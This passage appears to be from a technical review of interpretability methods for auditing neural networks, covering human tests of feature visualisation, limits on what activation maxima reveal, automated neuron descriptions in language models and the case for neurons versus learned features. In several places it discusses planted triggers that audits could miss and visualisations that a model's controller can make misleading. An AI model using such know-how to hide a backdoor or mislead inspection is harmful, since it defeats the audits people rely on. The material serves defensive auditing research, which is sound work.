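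Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues (2024), in *Choosing the right basis for interpretability*, tried to prevent guessing by elimination by picking bottom photographs from the same categories as the top ones. They collected 16,835 responses from 481 people across three experiments. For single neurons of ResNet50, accuracy was 78.8% in the original task and 76.2% with the control. For directions learned by a method related to sparse autoencoders, it was 83.5% and 85.1%. The gap between neurons and learned directions grew when guessing by elimination became harder. The gap was smaller in VGG16, an older network, where accuracy was 77.1% for neurons and 81.5% for learned directions. After reviewing the trials, Colin and colleagues concluded that the control had only partly worked.

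Two years later, most of the same group measured the effect of elimination directly in *Capability ≠ Interpretability* (Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues, 2026). They replaced the top reference photographs with ones from the middle of the unit's range, ranked 25,000th out of 50,000. These carry almost no information about what the unit detects, so participants should have scored 50%, but 62 people scored 60.0% on ResNet-50 and 46 people scored 53.6% on a vision transformer.

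The 2023 study reported 83% for ResNet-50 and 80% for this vision transformer. The utility over the new baselines is 23 points for ResNet-50 and about 26 for the transformer, which reverses their order. The comparison between synthetic images and photographs is probably more reliable, because elimination should help in both conditions. Still, the early scores overstate how well people understood the units.

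### Newer methods and models

The tests described so far used synthetic images from the 2017 method or close variants of it, and later methods produce much clearer pictures. Fel and colleagues tested one of these, their own method MACO, which fixes the strength of each frequency, by giving 174 people the task with the hidden patches. People who saw MACO images chose correctly more often than people who saw images from the 2017 method, who did not do significantly better than people who saw no images. The vision transformer was harder to predict than the two convolutional networks. However, all the units in this test were class outputs, whose purpose an auditor already knows.

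VITAL, which matches the activations of real images, did better than MACO on all three tasks in a study with 58 people. Görgün and colleagues asked them to rate how well an image fitted a class name, to rate how well images for an inner neuron fitted the photographs that activate it most, and to describe an image in their own words. In the last task, the median similarity between people's descriptions and the correct class was more than 0.2 higher for VITAL than for other methods. The second task favours VITAL, because VITAL uses such photographs as its references. More importantly, people did not have to predict an activation in any of the tasks, and an image can be easy to name but leave out half of what the unit responds to.

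The largest recent test is the main experiment in Colin and colleagues (2026), which compared six vision transformers using features that sparse autoencoders had learned from each model's last layer. Participants saw a MACO image, nine top-activating photographs and heatmaps showing where the feature was active in them. They then either clicked where they expected the feature to be active in a new photograph, or described the feature in words. Neither task let participants answer by ruling out a wrong option. The analysis covers about 13,400 responses from 377 people.

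| Model | Training data | Click score | Agreement between descriptions | Confidence (1 to 5) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-S | labelled images | 80.3 | 0.493 | 3.43 |
| ViT-B | labelled images | 86 | 0.519 | 3.61 |
| DINOv2 | images alone | 71 | 0.433 | 3.68 |
| DINOv3 | images alone | 79.6 | 0.458 | 3.41 |
| CLIP | images with text | 79.7 | 0.440 | 3.51 |
| SigLIP | images with text | 71.4 | 0.443 | 3.38 |

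A click on a spot with average activation scores 50, and a click on the most active spot scores 100. The four general-purpose models in the lower rows all did worse than ViT-B, which is about the same size. Participants were most confident about DINOv2, although it had the lowest click score and the least agreement between descriptions. An auditor's confidence that they understand a unit is therefore poor evidence that they do.

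Features that were active in a small part of the image were easier to understand. Across the six models, the rank correlation between this property and the click score was 0.91. ImageNet accuracy had no significant correlation with the click score. However, the estimate was −0.48, and six models are too few to rule out the negative trend that the automated study found across 835 models. Participants saw the synthetic image, photographs and heatmaps together, so the study could not measure how much the synthetic image helped.

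### What a maximum can guarantee

*Don't trust your eyes* (Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2023) examines when activating images are guaranteed to help predict what a unit does, however good the method that makes them. It treats the unit as a function f that maps an image with d values, each between 0 and 1, to an activation between 0 and 1. The user receives the exact images with the highest and lowest activations, along with both activations, f_max and f_min, which is more than any real method provides. The user can then apply any rule to predict f(x) for a new image x.

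One rule ignores the images and always predicts the midpoint, (f_max + f_min)/2. It is never wrong by more than half the range. Geirhos and colleagues prove that no rule can guarantee anything better if the user knows only that f is a neural network, even a trained one. For any rule and any f, there is another network f′ with the same two extreme images and the same two activations, and on f′ the rule's largest error is at least

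(f_max − f_min) / 2

The same holds for piecewise linear functions and for monotonic functions. A second theorem covers an easier question, whether f(x) is closer to the maximum or the minimum. No rule can guarantee the right answer to this question either, for any of these classes or for convex functions.

The extremes fully determine f only if f is constant or is a straight line in a single variable. In other cases, if the user knows a low enough limit on how fast f can change between nearby images, the extremes can show whether f(x) is closer to the maximum or the minimum, but not its exact value.

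It may seem surprising that two variables are enough to break the guarantee for linear functions. Consider

f(x) = 0.9x₁ + 0.1x₂ and g(x) = 0.1x₁ + 0.9x₂

Both f and g are lowest at (0, 0), where they equal 0, and highest at (1, 1), where they equal 1, but at (1, 0) f is 0.9 and g is 0.1. The lowest and highest images fail to distinguish f from g because each pixel is limited separately. If the limit is instead on the length of the whole image, as in the two-pixel example of gradient ascent, the best image points along the weights, and a user who knows that the unit is linear can work out the weights exactly. This rarely helps in practice because units deep in a network are not linear.

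The theorems show that, in the worst case, any rule would fail on some networks, but not how often this happens with trained networks. People's scores in the experiments were mostly above chance, so extreme images do carry some information about real units. The theorems also assume that the user has only the two extremes. Someone who can run the network on more images has more evidence about what a unit does.

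Geirhos and colleagues also tested an unmodified network, GoogLeNet. They made synthetic images to activate its class outputs and compared the activations these images produce in each earlier layer with those that photographs produce. They scaled similarity so that 1 is typical of two photographs of the same class and 0 of photographs of different classes. In roughly the first two thirds of the layers, the synthetic images scored close to 0. In many of these layers, photographs of cats were no more similar to synthetic cats than to photographs of flowers, aeroplanes or pizza. The similarity rose only in the last third. Geirhos and colleagues conclude that the network processes synthetic and natural images along largely different paths, and that the synthetic images therefore don't explain how it processes natural ones.

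This is good evidence against reading the 2017 images as typical inputs. Part of the gap may not count against the images, since photographs of one class often share a background, which makes them similar in ways unrelated to the class. The result also covers only one network and one method. VITAL might do better on the same check because it matches activations in several layers. Görgün and colleagues compared images of five dog breeds in the layer before the output. VITAL's images fell among the photographs of the correct breed, while those from the Fourier-based methods collapsed to a single point far from any photograph.

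Someone who controls a model can also make its visualisations misleading while leaving its behaviour on ordinary images almost unchanged, so Geirhos and colleagues consider visualisations unreliable for audits by outsiders.

### A second pattern at 90% of the maximum

A small example shows how an accurate visualisation can still leave out something important. Let a unit compute

a(x) = max(u · x, v · x), with |x| ≤ 1

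where u and v are perpendicular patterns of length 5 and 4.5. The image u/5 gives an activation of 5, the highest possible. The image v/4.5 gives 4.5, or 90% of the maximum. Suppose the optimiser finds u/5. This image contains no trace of v, so the auditor describes the unit as a detector of u and predicts an activation of 0 for v/4.5. The prediction is wrong by 4.5. Borowski and colleagues mention the same problem for features that reach, for example, 70% of the maximum.

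Several remedies could reveal v:

- **More starting points.** Gradient ascent follows whichever pattern is ahead at the start. From random noise this is v about half the time, so a few runs will probably find both. The auditor has to keep all the results, because keeping only the image with the highest activation discards v every time.
- **Diverse optimisation.** Two copies of u/5 have a total activation of 10, while one image of each pattern has 9.5. A term that rewards differences will favour the mixed pair if it adds more than 0.5.
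- **Natural examples.** Photographs that contain v will show it, provided they rank high enough. If a hundred photographs match u well enough to reach 4.6, even a perfect match for v comes after all of them, and a gallery of the top nine shows only u.
- **The full activation range.** Sampling photographs from every level of activation, and not only from the top, avoids this problem. It reveals v if the dataset contains enough examples of it.

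All four can fail on a unit that responds to v only when the match is fairly close. Let e = v/4.5, and replace v · x with 9(e · x) − 4.5. The activation for the image e is still 4.5. For random noise, e · x is close to 0, so the new term is about −4.5 and the ascent follows u from almost every starting point. A reward for diversity pushes the second image away from u, but the ascent has no gradient towards v until e · x is about 0.5. If v is also missing from the dataset, neither the top photographs nor a sample of the full range will show it. A planted trigger could behave this way.

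### Visualisation as a source of hypotheses

Supporters of feature visualisation reply that it is meant only to suggest claims worth testing, not to settle what a unit does. In the approach that Borowski and colleagues call "natural science", researchers study a network closely, make claims about its parts and keep each claim until an experiment refutes it. Fel and colleagues likewise present MACO as a complement to other methods. Even Geirhos and colleagues recommend visualisations for exploring a network, though not for confirming conclusions, and advise combining them with dataset examples.

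This is a good answer to the theorems, which concern predicting what a unit does from its extremes alone. It also makes the finding about different paths much less of a concern, since researchers can form a hypothesis from an unnatural image and then test it on natural ones.

The reply is less convincing against the experiments with people, because photographs usually provide better hypotheses and need no optimisation. The best argument for synthetic images is still that they might reveal a trigger the dataset lacks. The prediction tests by Borowski, Zimmermann and their colleagues could not measure this, because people only had to predict activations for photographs and altered photographs. The results may therefore underrate synthetic images for security work, but they provide no evidence that synthetic images succeed at it.

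The reply does not solve the problem of the missing pattern. In the example, the claim that the unit detects u would pass the obvious tests, because adding u to an image raises the activation and covering it up lowers it. To refute the claim that the unit detects only u, the auditor has to look for images without u that still produce a high activation. That search works if the available images include v. If they don't, the auditor has no reason to suspect that v exists, and more tests of whether the unit detects u won't reveal it.

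## Finding and describing what activates a language model neuron

Gradient ascent constructs an image by changing pixel values a little at a time. Text can't be changed this way because no word lies halfway between "cat" and "dog", so an auditor of a language model needs other ways to find activating inputs. One advantage of text over pictures is that another language model can read the activating passages for every neuron in the network and describe what each neuron's passages have in common.

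### Why gradient ascent fails on tokens

A language model converts each token into a list of numbers, its embedding, before the first layer. Gradient ascent can adjust those numbers to increase a neuron's activation, but the result almost never matches the embedding of a real token. Replacing it with the nearest real token's embedding can lose much of the activation.

The two-pixel neuron from the discussion of images shows how this happens. Let its two inputs now be the embedding of a single token:

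a(x) = ReLU(3x₁ + 4x₂), with |x| ≤ 1

Gradient ascent ends at (0.6, 0.8), where the activation is 5. Suppose the vocabulary has only two tokens, with embeddings (0.5, 0.3) and (0, 1). The first is nearer to the optimum, at a distance of 0.51 compared with 0.63, but its activation is only 2.7, whereas the second would have given 4.

### Searching a corpus

Auditors usually search existing text instead. They run the model over a large corpus, record the neuron's activation at every token, and keep the passages with the highest values, marking the tokens where they occur. Choi, Huang and colleagues (2024) did this for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct in *Scaling Automatic Neuron Description*, using a corpus of chat conversations and 10 billion tokens of web text. They cut the text into passages of at most 95 tokens and ranked each passage by its highest activation. Because the model's neurons are gated,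 they kept one list for the most positive activations and another for the most negative.

The passages that produce a neuron's most negative and most positive activations can be related. One neuron's most negative activations came from passages about Portland, Puget Sound and other places in the Pacific Northwest, while its most positive came from phrases such as "east coast" and "eastern sierra".

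A single pass over the corpus gives the activations of all neurons, so examining thousands of them takes little compute per neuron. The output can only contain text from the corpus, which may not include a rare trigger.

### Optimising the tokens

Thompson, Straznickas and Sklar (2024), in *Fluent dreaming for language models*, construct new text instead. Their method starts from random 12-token prompts and looks for a prompt t that maximises

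L(t) = a(t) − λH(t)

H is the prompt's average cross-entropy, which measures how badly a language model predicts each token from the ones before it. H is low for ordinary text and high for gibberish, so this term has the same role as the regulariser in feature visualisation.

The gradient is still useful as a guide to which replacements to try. If g is the gradient of L with respect to the embedding at some position, then replacing the token there changes L by roughly

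(e_new − e_old) · g

where the e's are the two tokens' embeddings. This estimate is unreliable because a change of token is a large step. The method therefore uses it only to make a shortlist, runs the model on a random sample from the shortlist and keeps the prompts with the best actual scores. It repeats this 300 times, which takes about 200 seconds per neuron on one graphics processor.

No single value of λ suits every neuron, so the method optimises for eight values at once. Two prompts that Thompson and colleagues found for a neuron in Pythia-12B show the trade-off. One is fluent, ends in "so for example", and has an activation of 7.34 and a cross-entropy of 3.48. The other is gibberish containing "Thedate*KKril%). example," and has an activation of 10.16 and a cross-entropy of 8.16. The gibberish prompt ranks higher only if λ is below about 0.6. For comparison, 12-token stretches of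 the Pile, a large text collection, have an average cross-entropy of 3.7.

This neuron responds to phrases that introduce examples. The optimised prompts included the Spanish "ejemplo", the misspelling "Exsample" and doubled phrases such as "ie example, if". This suggests that separate parts of the circuit detect "i.e." and "example" and that their effects add up. Thompson and colleagues compared the prompts with the neuron's top 64 passages from 500 million tokens of the Pile. At a cross-entropy of 4, the optimised prompts reached activations 1 to 1.5 higher than the passages did.

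The method is less dependable than these cases suggest. Over 60 runs on the same neuron, the highest activation varied from 2.4 to 10.2. Activations below 5 came from many kinds of prompt unrelated to examples, so an unlucky run could have missed the neuron's main function. For another neuron, in layer 3, the optimised prompts produced stronger activations than the corpus text did. But they mixed list numbers, words like "modules" and the word "depending", and Thompson and colleagues could not work out what the neuron does.

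They also looked for prompts that align the residual stream with random directions, 50 in each of seven layers. When any prompt was allowed, optimisation beat a search of 100 million tokens. Among reasonably fluent prompts, the corpus search did slightly better, so much of optimisation's advantage comes from strange text. Such text may be useful to an auditor, since someone who plants a trigger has good reason to choose a phrase that ordinary users never type.

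### Having a model write the test passages

A language model can also write the inputs. Given some activating passages or a first description of the neuron, it writes new passages and uses the resulting activations to revise both the passages and the description. For the neuron above, it might try "for instance" and "such as" to test whether the neuron responds to the meaning or only to certain words, then "exam" to check that similar spelling alone doesn't activate it.

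The passages are fluent without a fluency penalty, and each one tests a specific hypothesis. Passages that fail to activate the neuron are as informative as those that succeed, because they show where its response stops. But this method tests only hypotheses the writer proposes, whereas gradient-guided search can find "Exsample" without anyone suggesting misspellings.

### Automated descriptions and their scores

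In 2023 researchers at OpenAI had GPT-4 describe all 307,200 neurons of GPT-2 XL. The procedure of Bills, Cammarata and colleagues (2023), in *Language models can explain neurons in language models*, has three steps:

1. GPT-4 reads passages that strongly activate a neuron and proposes a short description.
2. GPT-4 receives the description and other passages, without their activations, and predicts the activation at each token on a scale from 0 to 10.
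3. The score is the correlation between the predicted and actual activations.

With s for the predicted values, a for the actual ones and bars for averages, the correlation is

r = Σ(s_i − s̄)(a_i − ā) / √( Σ(s_i − s̄)² · Σ(a_i − ā)² )

Suppose the actual activations of four tokens are 0, 0, 2 and 10, and the predictions are 0, 0, 6 and 6. Both averages are 3. The numerator is 9 + 9 − 3 + 21 = 36 and the denominator is √(36 × 68), or about 49.5, so r is 0.73. The predictions based on the description are correct about which two tokens activate the neuron, but miss that the fourth token activates it more strongly than the third.

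Most descriptions scored poorly, with an average of about 0.15. More than 1,000 neurons had descriptions that scored at least 0.8, although OpenAI considered most of those neurons uninteresting. Scores improved when GPT-4 generated possible counterexamples and revised the description after seeing the neuron's activations on them. This procedure was an early version of the agent method.

Even descriptions with high scores were often inaccurate. In *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons*, Huang, Geiger and colleagues (2023) tested 300 of the neurons whose descriptions scored at least 0.8. For each neuron, they had GPT-3.5 write sentences containing examples of what the description covers, and they searched a corpus for text that activates the neuron. Only 64% of the cases covered by the description activated the neuron (precision), and the description covered only 50%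 of the cases that activated it (recall). One neuron described as responding to "days of the week" activated for Wednesday but not for Thursday. Among these 300 neurons, the original score had a correlation of −0.1 with the new measure.

The score misses such errors because Bills and colleagues computed it on only ten passages, five from the top of the neuron's range and five at random. Huang and colleagues give the example of a neuron that responds only to "2000" and has the description "year 2000 and 2001". The mistake lowers the score only if one of the five random passages contains "2001". If a fraction p of all passages does, the probability of this is

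1 − (1 − p)⁵ ≈ 5p

With p at one in 10,000, the wrong description would get a perfect score 99.95% of the time.

Huang and colleagues also tested whether the neurons affect what the model does. For a neuron described as responding to years, for example, they could run the model on "The year after 2023 is" and replace the neuron's activation with its value from a prompt about a different year. If the neuron carried the year, the answer would change accordingly. They found no evidence that the neurons have this kind of effect. This is only weak evidence against the descriptions, since other neurons may carry the same information and outweigh the one that changed.

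### Cheaper descriptions, and several per neuron

Choi and colleagues described all 458,752 neurons of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, at both ends of their activation range, for about 4.6 cents per neuron. Their main improvement was to generate 25 candidate descriptions and keep the highest-scoring one. For neuron 8883 in layer 31, the candidate "specific terms related to technical information or official documentation" scored 0.01, while a list of word fragments such as "ab", "stab" and "LAB" scored 0.86. To make this much scoring affordable, they trained a small model to predict the activations and trained the model that writes the descriptions on those that had scored best earlier.

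On 100 random neurons, the automated descriptions scored 0.61 on average and a human expert's scored 0.55, even though the expert could see the scores and revise. The model that predicted the activations had been trained on automated descriptions, which may have raised their scores. With a larger model that had no such training, the automated descriptions scored 0.38 and the expert's scored 0.34. The ranking stayed the same, but the scores depend heavily on which model makes the predictions.

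Choi and colleagues scored descriptions on 20 top passages and only five random ones, so an overly broad description could still do well, as it could in 2023. They found "bible" neurons that were active on text unrelated to the Bible and concluded that the method needs a score based on precision.

A single description also doesn't work well for a neuron that responds to several things. *NeuronScope* (Liu, Miao and colleagues, 2026) uses one model to write a long description, a second to split it into separate conditions, and a clustering program to group similar conditions. Another model then revises each group's description up to five times and is given the score after each attempt. In three models, revision raised the average score by 0.05 to 0.10. The method found about five concepts per neuron in Llama-3.1-8B and between two and three in Gemma-2-2B and Qwen3-4B.

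These counts may be too high, because the neurons were the 200 most frequently active in each layer and because the groups can overlap. The earlier method described one Llama neuron as responding to the names of certain American towns with universities. Liu and colleagues replaced this with three descriptions: the token "Rolla", towns known for notable institutions, and any populated place in the world. The third includes the other two and doesn't help an auditor predict which places activate the neuron.

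### Goodfire's three tests

In November 2026, Tigges and colleagues at the interpretability company Goodfire ran more demanding tests of neuron descriptions. AI agents experimented on neurons of Qwen3.6-35B-A3B and wrote a description of each neuron. A separate judge model then used the descriptions in three ways.

The judge first predicted whether a neuron would be active in a passage, and it was right 95% of the time when the inactive passages were random text. This is a large improvement on the vague descriptions of 2023, but random text is easy to rule out. The description "days of the week" would do very well on this test even if the neuron did not activate on "Thursday".

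The next test measured how much a description's mistakes matter to the model. Ablating a neuron makes the model's predictions worse, which increases its loss. The judge predicted the neuron's activation at each token from the description alone, and these predictions took the place of the real activations. The score is the share of the damage that this repairs:

share recovered = (loss after ablation − loss with predictions) / (loss after ablation − best achievable loss)

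Tigges and colleagues recovered 73% of the loss that the best achievable repair would recover. If ablation raised the loss from 2.00 to 2.10, for example, and the best achievable repair brought it back to 2.02, this would correspond to a loss of about 2.04. Unlike a correlation, this measure gives little weight to errors that don't affect the output. However, it applies only where the neuron is strongly active, which is also where Tigges and colleagues found that neurons matter most and are easiest to describe.

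In the last test, the judge wrote text intended to activate the neuron. The text produced stronger activations than anything in a corpus of 10 billion tokens, 20 times as much text as Thompson and colleagues searched. This is good evidence that the descriptions capture something that activates the neurons, since a property that only correlates with activation would be unlikely to produce stronger activations than the whole corpus. It is weaker evidence that the descriptions are complete, because a writer can raise the activation by including more of a known concept, as "ie example, if" does, without discovering a second one.

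*Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability* (testingthewaters, 2026), a response on the forum LessWrong, notes that one purpose of interpretability is to anticipate what models do in unexpected situations. A description that is highly accurate on ordinary text may not hold in those situations. The writing test partly addresses this problem because it goes beyond the corpus, but it still starts from a description of what the agents found.

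### What the neuron writes

A list of activating passages describes only a neuron's input, not its effect. OpenAI gave the example of a neuron that is active on full stops. The neuron might raise the probability that the next word starts with a capital letter, or it might help count sentences, and the passages that activate it most would look the same in both cases.

The other half of the description covers the vector w_down, which the neuron adds to the residual stream in proportion to its activation. One way to interpret this vector is the logit lens, which multiplies it by W_U, the matrix the model uses to turn the final residual stream into a score for every token. The highest-scoring tokens are the ones the neuron promotes. This method assumes that a direction means the same thing in every layer.

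Transformer Circuits Thread's *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* corrects for changes between layers with the Jacobian lens, or J-lens. For each layer ℓ it computes an average matrix of derivatives,

J_ℓ = average of ∂h_final,t′ / ∂h_ℓ,t

where h_ℓ,t is the residual stream at layer ℓ and token t, and t′ is the same token or a later one. The average runs over token positions in 1,000 prompts. J_ℓ thus estimates how a small addition at layer ℓ usually changes the final state, both immediately and later in the text. Reading a neuron's output then means ranking the tokens by W_U J_ℓ w_down. A negative activation reverses the ranking.

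An example with a two-coordinate residual stream shows how the logit lens and the J-lens differ. Suppose that in the final layer the first coordinate promotes "Mary" and the second promotes "John", and that the layers after the neuron swap the two coordinates on average. Under the logit lens, a neuron with w_down = (2, 0.5) appears to promote mainly "Mary". The J-lens accounts for the swap by first turning the vector into (0.5, 2), which correctly shows that the neuron promotes mainly "John".

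The real "John" neuron, which Shone and Dunlap found in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, shows why an auditor needs to know both what activates a neuron and what its output promotes. The neuron looks polysemantic from its activating prompts, which are about password cracking and a Gospel, but its output promotes "John" in both cases. The description that leaves out John came from the method of Choi and colleagues, which only considers when a neuron is active.

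An auditor can also read a neuron's output without any text that activates it. The auditor could rank the tokens for every neuron in a model and perhaps find a neuron that promotes something suspicious, even if the corpus lacks the trigger. They would still have to find out separately when the neuron activates.

The "John" neuron is an easy case because it sits near the end of a 32-layer model and affects a single word. The J-lens covers only concepts that correspond to one token, and its readings are mostly noise in roughly the first third of a model's layers. A neuron whose output mainly affects other neurons may not have a clear reading. Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, attribute part of the noise to token positions with erratic gradients. Their version, the J++ lens, groups similar activations, computes a separate matrix for each group and mostly discards the groups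 that give poor readings. In their tests, it revealed the intermediate concepts in a model's reasoning more reliably than the J-lens.

### When the meaning changes with the corpus

The passages that activate a neuron can share an obvious theme that disappears when the auditor changes the corpus. *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT* (Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues, 2021) studied BERT, an older Google language model. The paper uses "neuron" to mean one of the 768 coordinates of the vector that represents a whole sentence in BERT's last layer, not an MLP neuron.

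The sentences that most activated neuron 221 differed between datasets. Those from Quora, a question-and-answer site, were questions about the meaning of songs. Those from a set of Wikipedia passages described events and began with a date. Those from a collection of novels described characters taking objects out of pockets and briefcases. Any one of these lists on its own would support a confident description of the neuron.

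Bolukbasi and colleagues checked how common this is using 25 randomly chosen neurons and four text collections. Two people looked for patterns in sets of ten sentences, without knowing whether the sentences were those that activated a neuron most strongly. Both found a pattern in 80% of the sets from neurons but in only 14% of the random sets. Each neuron had an average of 2.5 different patterns across the four collections.

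They also tested random directions, and both people found patterns in 82% of the sets. So a clear theme is not evidence that a neuron is a meaningful unit. BERT places similar sentences close together, so the sentences furthest in almost any direction tend to resemble one another. Each collection also occupies its own region of the space, so the sentences furthest in a given direction differ between collections.

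Some meaning did carry over between collections. Bolukbasi and colleagues counted the neuron-word pairs in which the word's frequency rose or fell steadily across the neuron's activation range. Within a single collection, 23% to 30% of pairs showed such a trend. For 5.9% of pairs, the trend went in the same direction in both the novels and the Wikipedia passages. Given the separate rates, about 3% would be expected to match if the trends in the two collections were unrelated.

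Bolukbasi and colleagues recommend testing every description on several datasets separately rather than pooling them into one corpus. When they compared the top ten activations from two datasets, the ranges overlapped only 38% of the time. In the remaining cases, all ten sentences from one dataset outranked all ten from the other, so a pooled search would have returned sentences from only one dataset and shown a single theme.

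It is unclear how far this applies to the MLP neurons of newer models. *Interpreting Context Look-ups in Transformers* (2024) studies neurons that promote one particular next token and argues that they probably avoid the illusion, because their output stays the same in every context. The prompts that most activated these neurons also came from at least two parts of the Pile. But the paper acknowledges that the illusion could still occur if a neuron reaches its maximum activation in only one kind of text.

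### Different concepts at different activation levels

Like the image unit with a second pattern at 90% of its maximum, a language model neuron may respond to a second concept too weakly for it to appear among the top passages. Haider, Rizwan and colleagues (2025), in *Neurons Speak in Ranges*, looked for this in several language models, including Llama-3.2-3B. Like Bolukbasi and colleagues, they use "neuron" for a coordinate of a layer's output. They recorded each neuron's activations on texts with known labels, such as news stories about business, sport, technology or world affairs. For each label c, they computed the average μ and standard deviation σ and assigned the label the range

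[μ − τσ, μ + τσ]

where τ sets the width. If technology stories have an average of 2, business stories an average of 4, and both a standard deviation of 0.5, then τ = 2 gives technology the range from 1 to 3 and business the range from 3 to 5. A list of the top passages would contain almost nothing but business.

Neuron 1525 of the Llama model had this kind of gradation. Texts with activations near the average for technology stories were about processors and chip designs. Texts near the upper end of the range also involved business, such as pricing plans for wireless internet access. Texts near the lower end were about genetically altered marathon runners and electronic voting by soldiers.

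Haider and colleagues then tested the ranges by erasing concepts. They changed a neuron only when its activation fell within the range for the concept they wanted to erase. This did less damage to the other concepts than masking the neuron completely, by up to 25 percentage points across their experiments and up to 14 on the Llama model. The result is the best evidence that the ranges play a causal role in the model and do not merely describe the data.

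Their evidence that neurons encode several concepts is less convincing. They count a neuron as polysemantic if it is among the 30% most active for more than one label, but a neuron with large activations on all text would also qualify, even though it doesn't distinguish between labels. The activation ranges also separated well mainly in the neurons most active for a label and overlapped more in the rest. The labels were four news topics, which are much broader than the concepts an auditor would look for.

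For MLP neurons, the lower activation ranges may matter less, since Tigges and colleagues found that most of a neuron's influence comes from its extreme activations. However, Choi and colleagues sometimes found that a behaviour of Llama depended on neurons activating well below the top of their range, in passages that the neurons' descriptions might not cover. An auditor who starts from a particular behaviour should therefore check how active each neuron was when the behaviour occurred before relying on a description of what activates it most.

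## Whether single neurons are a usable unit of analysis

An audit that starts from single neurons assumes that most neurons have a role a person can state briefly. For several years, most researchers doubted this and studied learned features instead. Several works from 2026 argue that researchers abandoned neurons too early. They report high figures for how many neurons are readable, but each work counts something different, and the figures come from ordinary text, where a planted behaviour would stay inactive.

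### Why the field left neurons

Doubts about using single neurons as the unit of analysis began with GoogLeNet, also called InceptionV1. One of its neurons responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars, and researchers could interpret almost no neurons in its last layer. In 2019, Cammarata and Chris Olah traced a circuit in which a car detector appeared to spread into unrelated dog neurons. Cammarata recalls that they concluded the network was storing the car among the dog neurons for later layers to recover.

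Superposition would explain such a circuit. Suppose a layer has four neurons and represents each concept by activating two of them. Four neurons form six pairs, so the layer can represent six concepts. Because each neuron belongs to three pairs, the inputs that activate it most show three unrelated concepts. The scheme works when only one concept is present. If the concepts for pairs (1, 2) and (3, 4) occur together, all four neurons are active, and later layers can't distinguish this from (1, 3) together with (2, 4).

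Single neurons were also hard to interpret in language models. In *Towards Monosemanticity*, Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023) studied a one-layer model with 512 neurons, one of which responded to academic citations, English dialogue, web requests and Korean text. According to Cammarata, the median neuron scored 0 out of 14 on their rubric, meaning the rater could not form any hypothesis about it. OpenAI's project to describe the neurons of GPT-2 XL found about 1.7% of them interpretable by its most generous measure.

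A polysemantic neuron is not proof of superposition, however. Bricken and colleagues tried to prevent superposition by training models in which only one neuron could be active at a time, and the neurons were still polysemantic. They explain this with a model that has a single on-off neuron. Its data contain four equally common concepts, A to D, which never occur together, and each predicts its own next token. If the neuron detects only A, the model is certain after A but has to guess among three tokens the rest of the time, so its average loss is

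(3/4) ln 3 ≈ 0.82

If the neuron is active for both A and B, the model always has to choose between two tokens, and the loss is

ln 2 ≈ 0.69

Training therefore favours the polysemantic neuron, even though that neuron shares nothing with any other neuron. *Superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* describes other ways that neurons can become polysemantic. For example, a network might have no more concepts than neurons but store them along directions that do not line up with single neurons.

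### What learned features gain

Bricken and colleagues decided to leave the model as it was and train a sparse autoencoder on its neurons' activations. With x for the activations of the layer's neurons, the autoencoder computes the strength of feature i as

h_i = ReLU( w_i · (x − b) + c_i )

and rebuilds the activations as x̂ = b + h₁d₁ + h₂d₂ + … Training minimises

|x − x̂|² + λ Σ h_i

The first term is the reconstruction error, and the second pushes most features to zero. A larger λ leaves fewer features active for each input but makes the reconstruction worse. In the four-neuron layer, an autoencoder could learn six features, one for each pair, and each feature's top examples would show a single concept.

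*Scaling Monosemanticity* (2026) compared 100 random features with 100 random MLP neurons in Claude 3 Sonnet, a 2024 Anthropic model, and found the features significantly more interpretable on average. The features were also more specific than the neurons in the preceding layer.

The best evidence from human tests is still the comparison by Colin and colleagues, in which the advantage of learned directions over neurons grew in deeper layers. The directions came from non-negative matrix factorisation, which approximates a table of activations A, with one row per image, as

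A ≈ Z Dᵀ

where neither Z nor D has negative entries. The columns of D are the learned directions. Colin and colleagues preferred this to a sparse autoencoder because activations after a ReLU are never negative, while an autoencoder can learn directions that point where no activation can go.

They also measured how closely each direction d lines up with a single one of the layer's p neurons:

alignment = (√p − |d|₁ / |d|₂) / (√p − 1)

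|d|₁ is the sum of the entries and |d|₂ the length of the vector. With four neurons, a direction that uses only one scores 1, an equal mixture of two scores 0.59, and an equal mixture of all four scores 0. ResNet50's directions were less aligned than VGG16's, which Colin and colleagues consider consistent with more superposition. People did about equally well on the two networks' neurons but better on ResNet50's learned directions than on VGG16's, so a test of neurons alone would have hidden the difference.

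Colin and colleagues define interpretability as visual coherence: whether people can recognise a common pattern in the images that most strongly activate a unit and find it in new ones. This measure gives little information about weaker activations, and both networks are about a decade old. The study is strong evidence that neurons can be a poor unit of analysis, but not that they are a poor one in current language models.

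Neurons can also give an incomplete picture of a layer. *Neuron-Based Explanations of Neural Networks Sacrifice Completeness and Interpretability* (Dey, Taylor and colleagues, 2025) compared the neurons of AlexNet, an image network from 2012, with principal components, the directions along which a layer's activations vary most. In one layer, covering 80% of the variance took 42 principal components but 2,782 neurons. Principal components were certain to do better on this measure, because they are defined to cover the most variance.

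Dey and colleagues' other tests are fairer. In most layers, removing the highest-variance components damaged accuracy more than removing the same number of high-variance neurons. They also showed 22 people two sequences of images for each neuron and component, one in order of activation and one shuffled. People identified the ordered sequence more often for components than for neurons. An auditor who examined only the most active neurons of AlexNet would therefore miss much of what its layers do.

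### What learned features cost

Neurons are already part of the model, whereas an autoencoder must be trained separately for each layer. Bricken and colleagues used 8 billion activation vectors from a one-layer model to train autoencoders with 512 to 131,072 features. The auditor then studies the autoencoder's reconstruction x̂ instead of the original activation x, and misses anything the reconstruction loses. This matters for security work because a behaviour that almost never occurs adds almost nothing to the average error, so there is little pressure during training to learn a feature for it.

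Some of the features may also be products of the training run rather than of the model. In *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders*, Shabalin and Piotrowski (2026) trained pairs of transcoders, which resemble sparse autoencoders but predict an MLP layer's output from its input. Both transcoders in a pair were trained on the same layer of Google's Gemma 3 4B and differed only in their random starting values. In the largest pair, with about a million features each, only about 22,000 features in one had a close match in the other. The layer has 10,240 neurons, or 20,480 if the positive and negative ends of each are counted separately.

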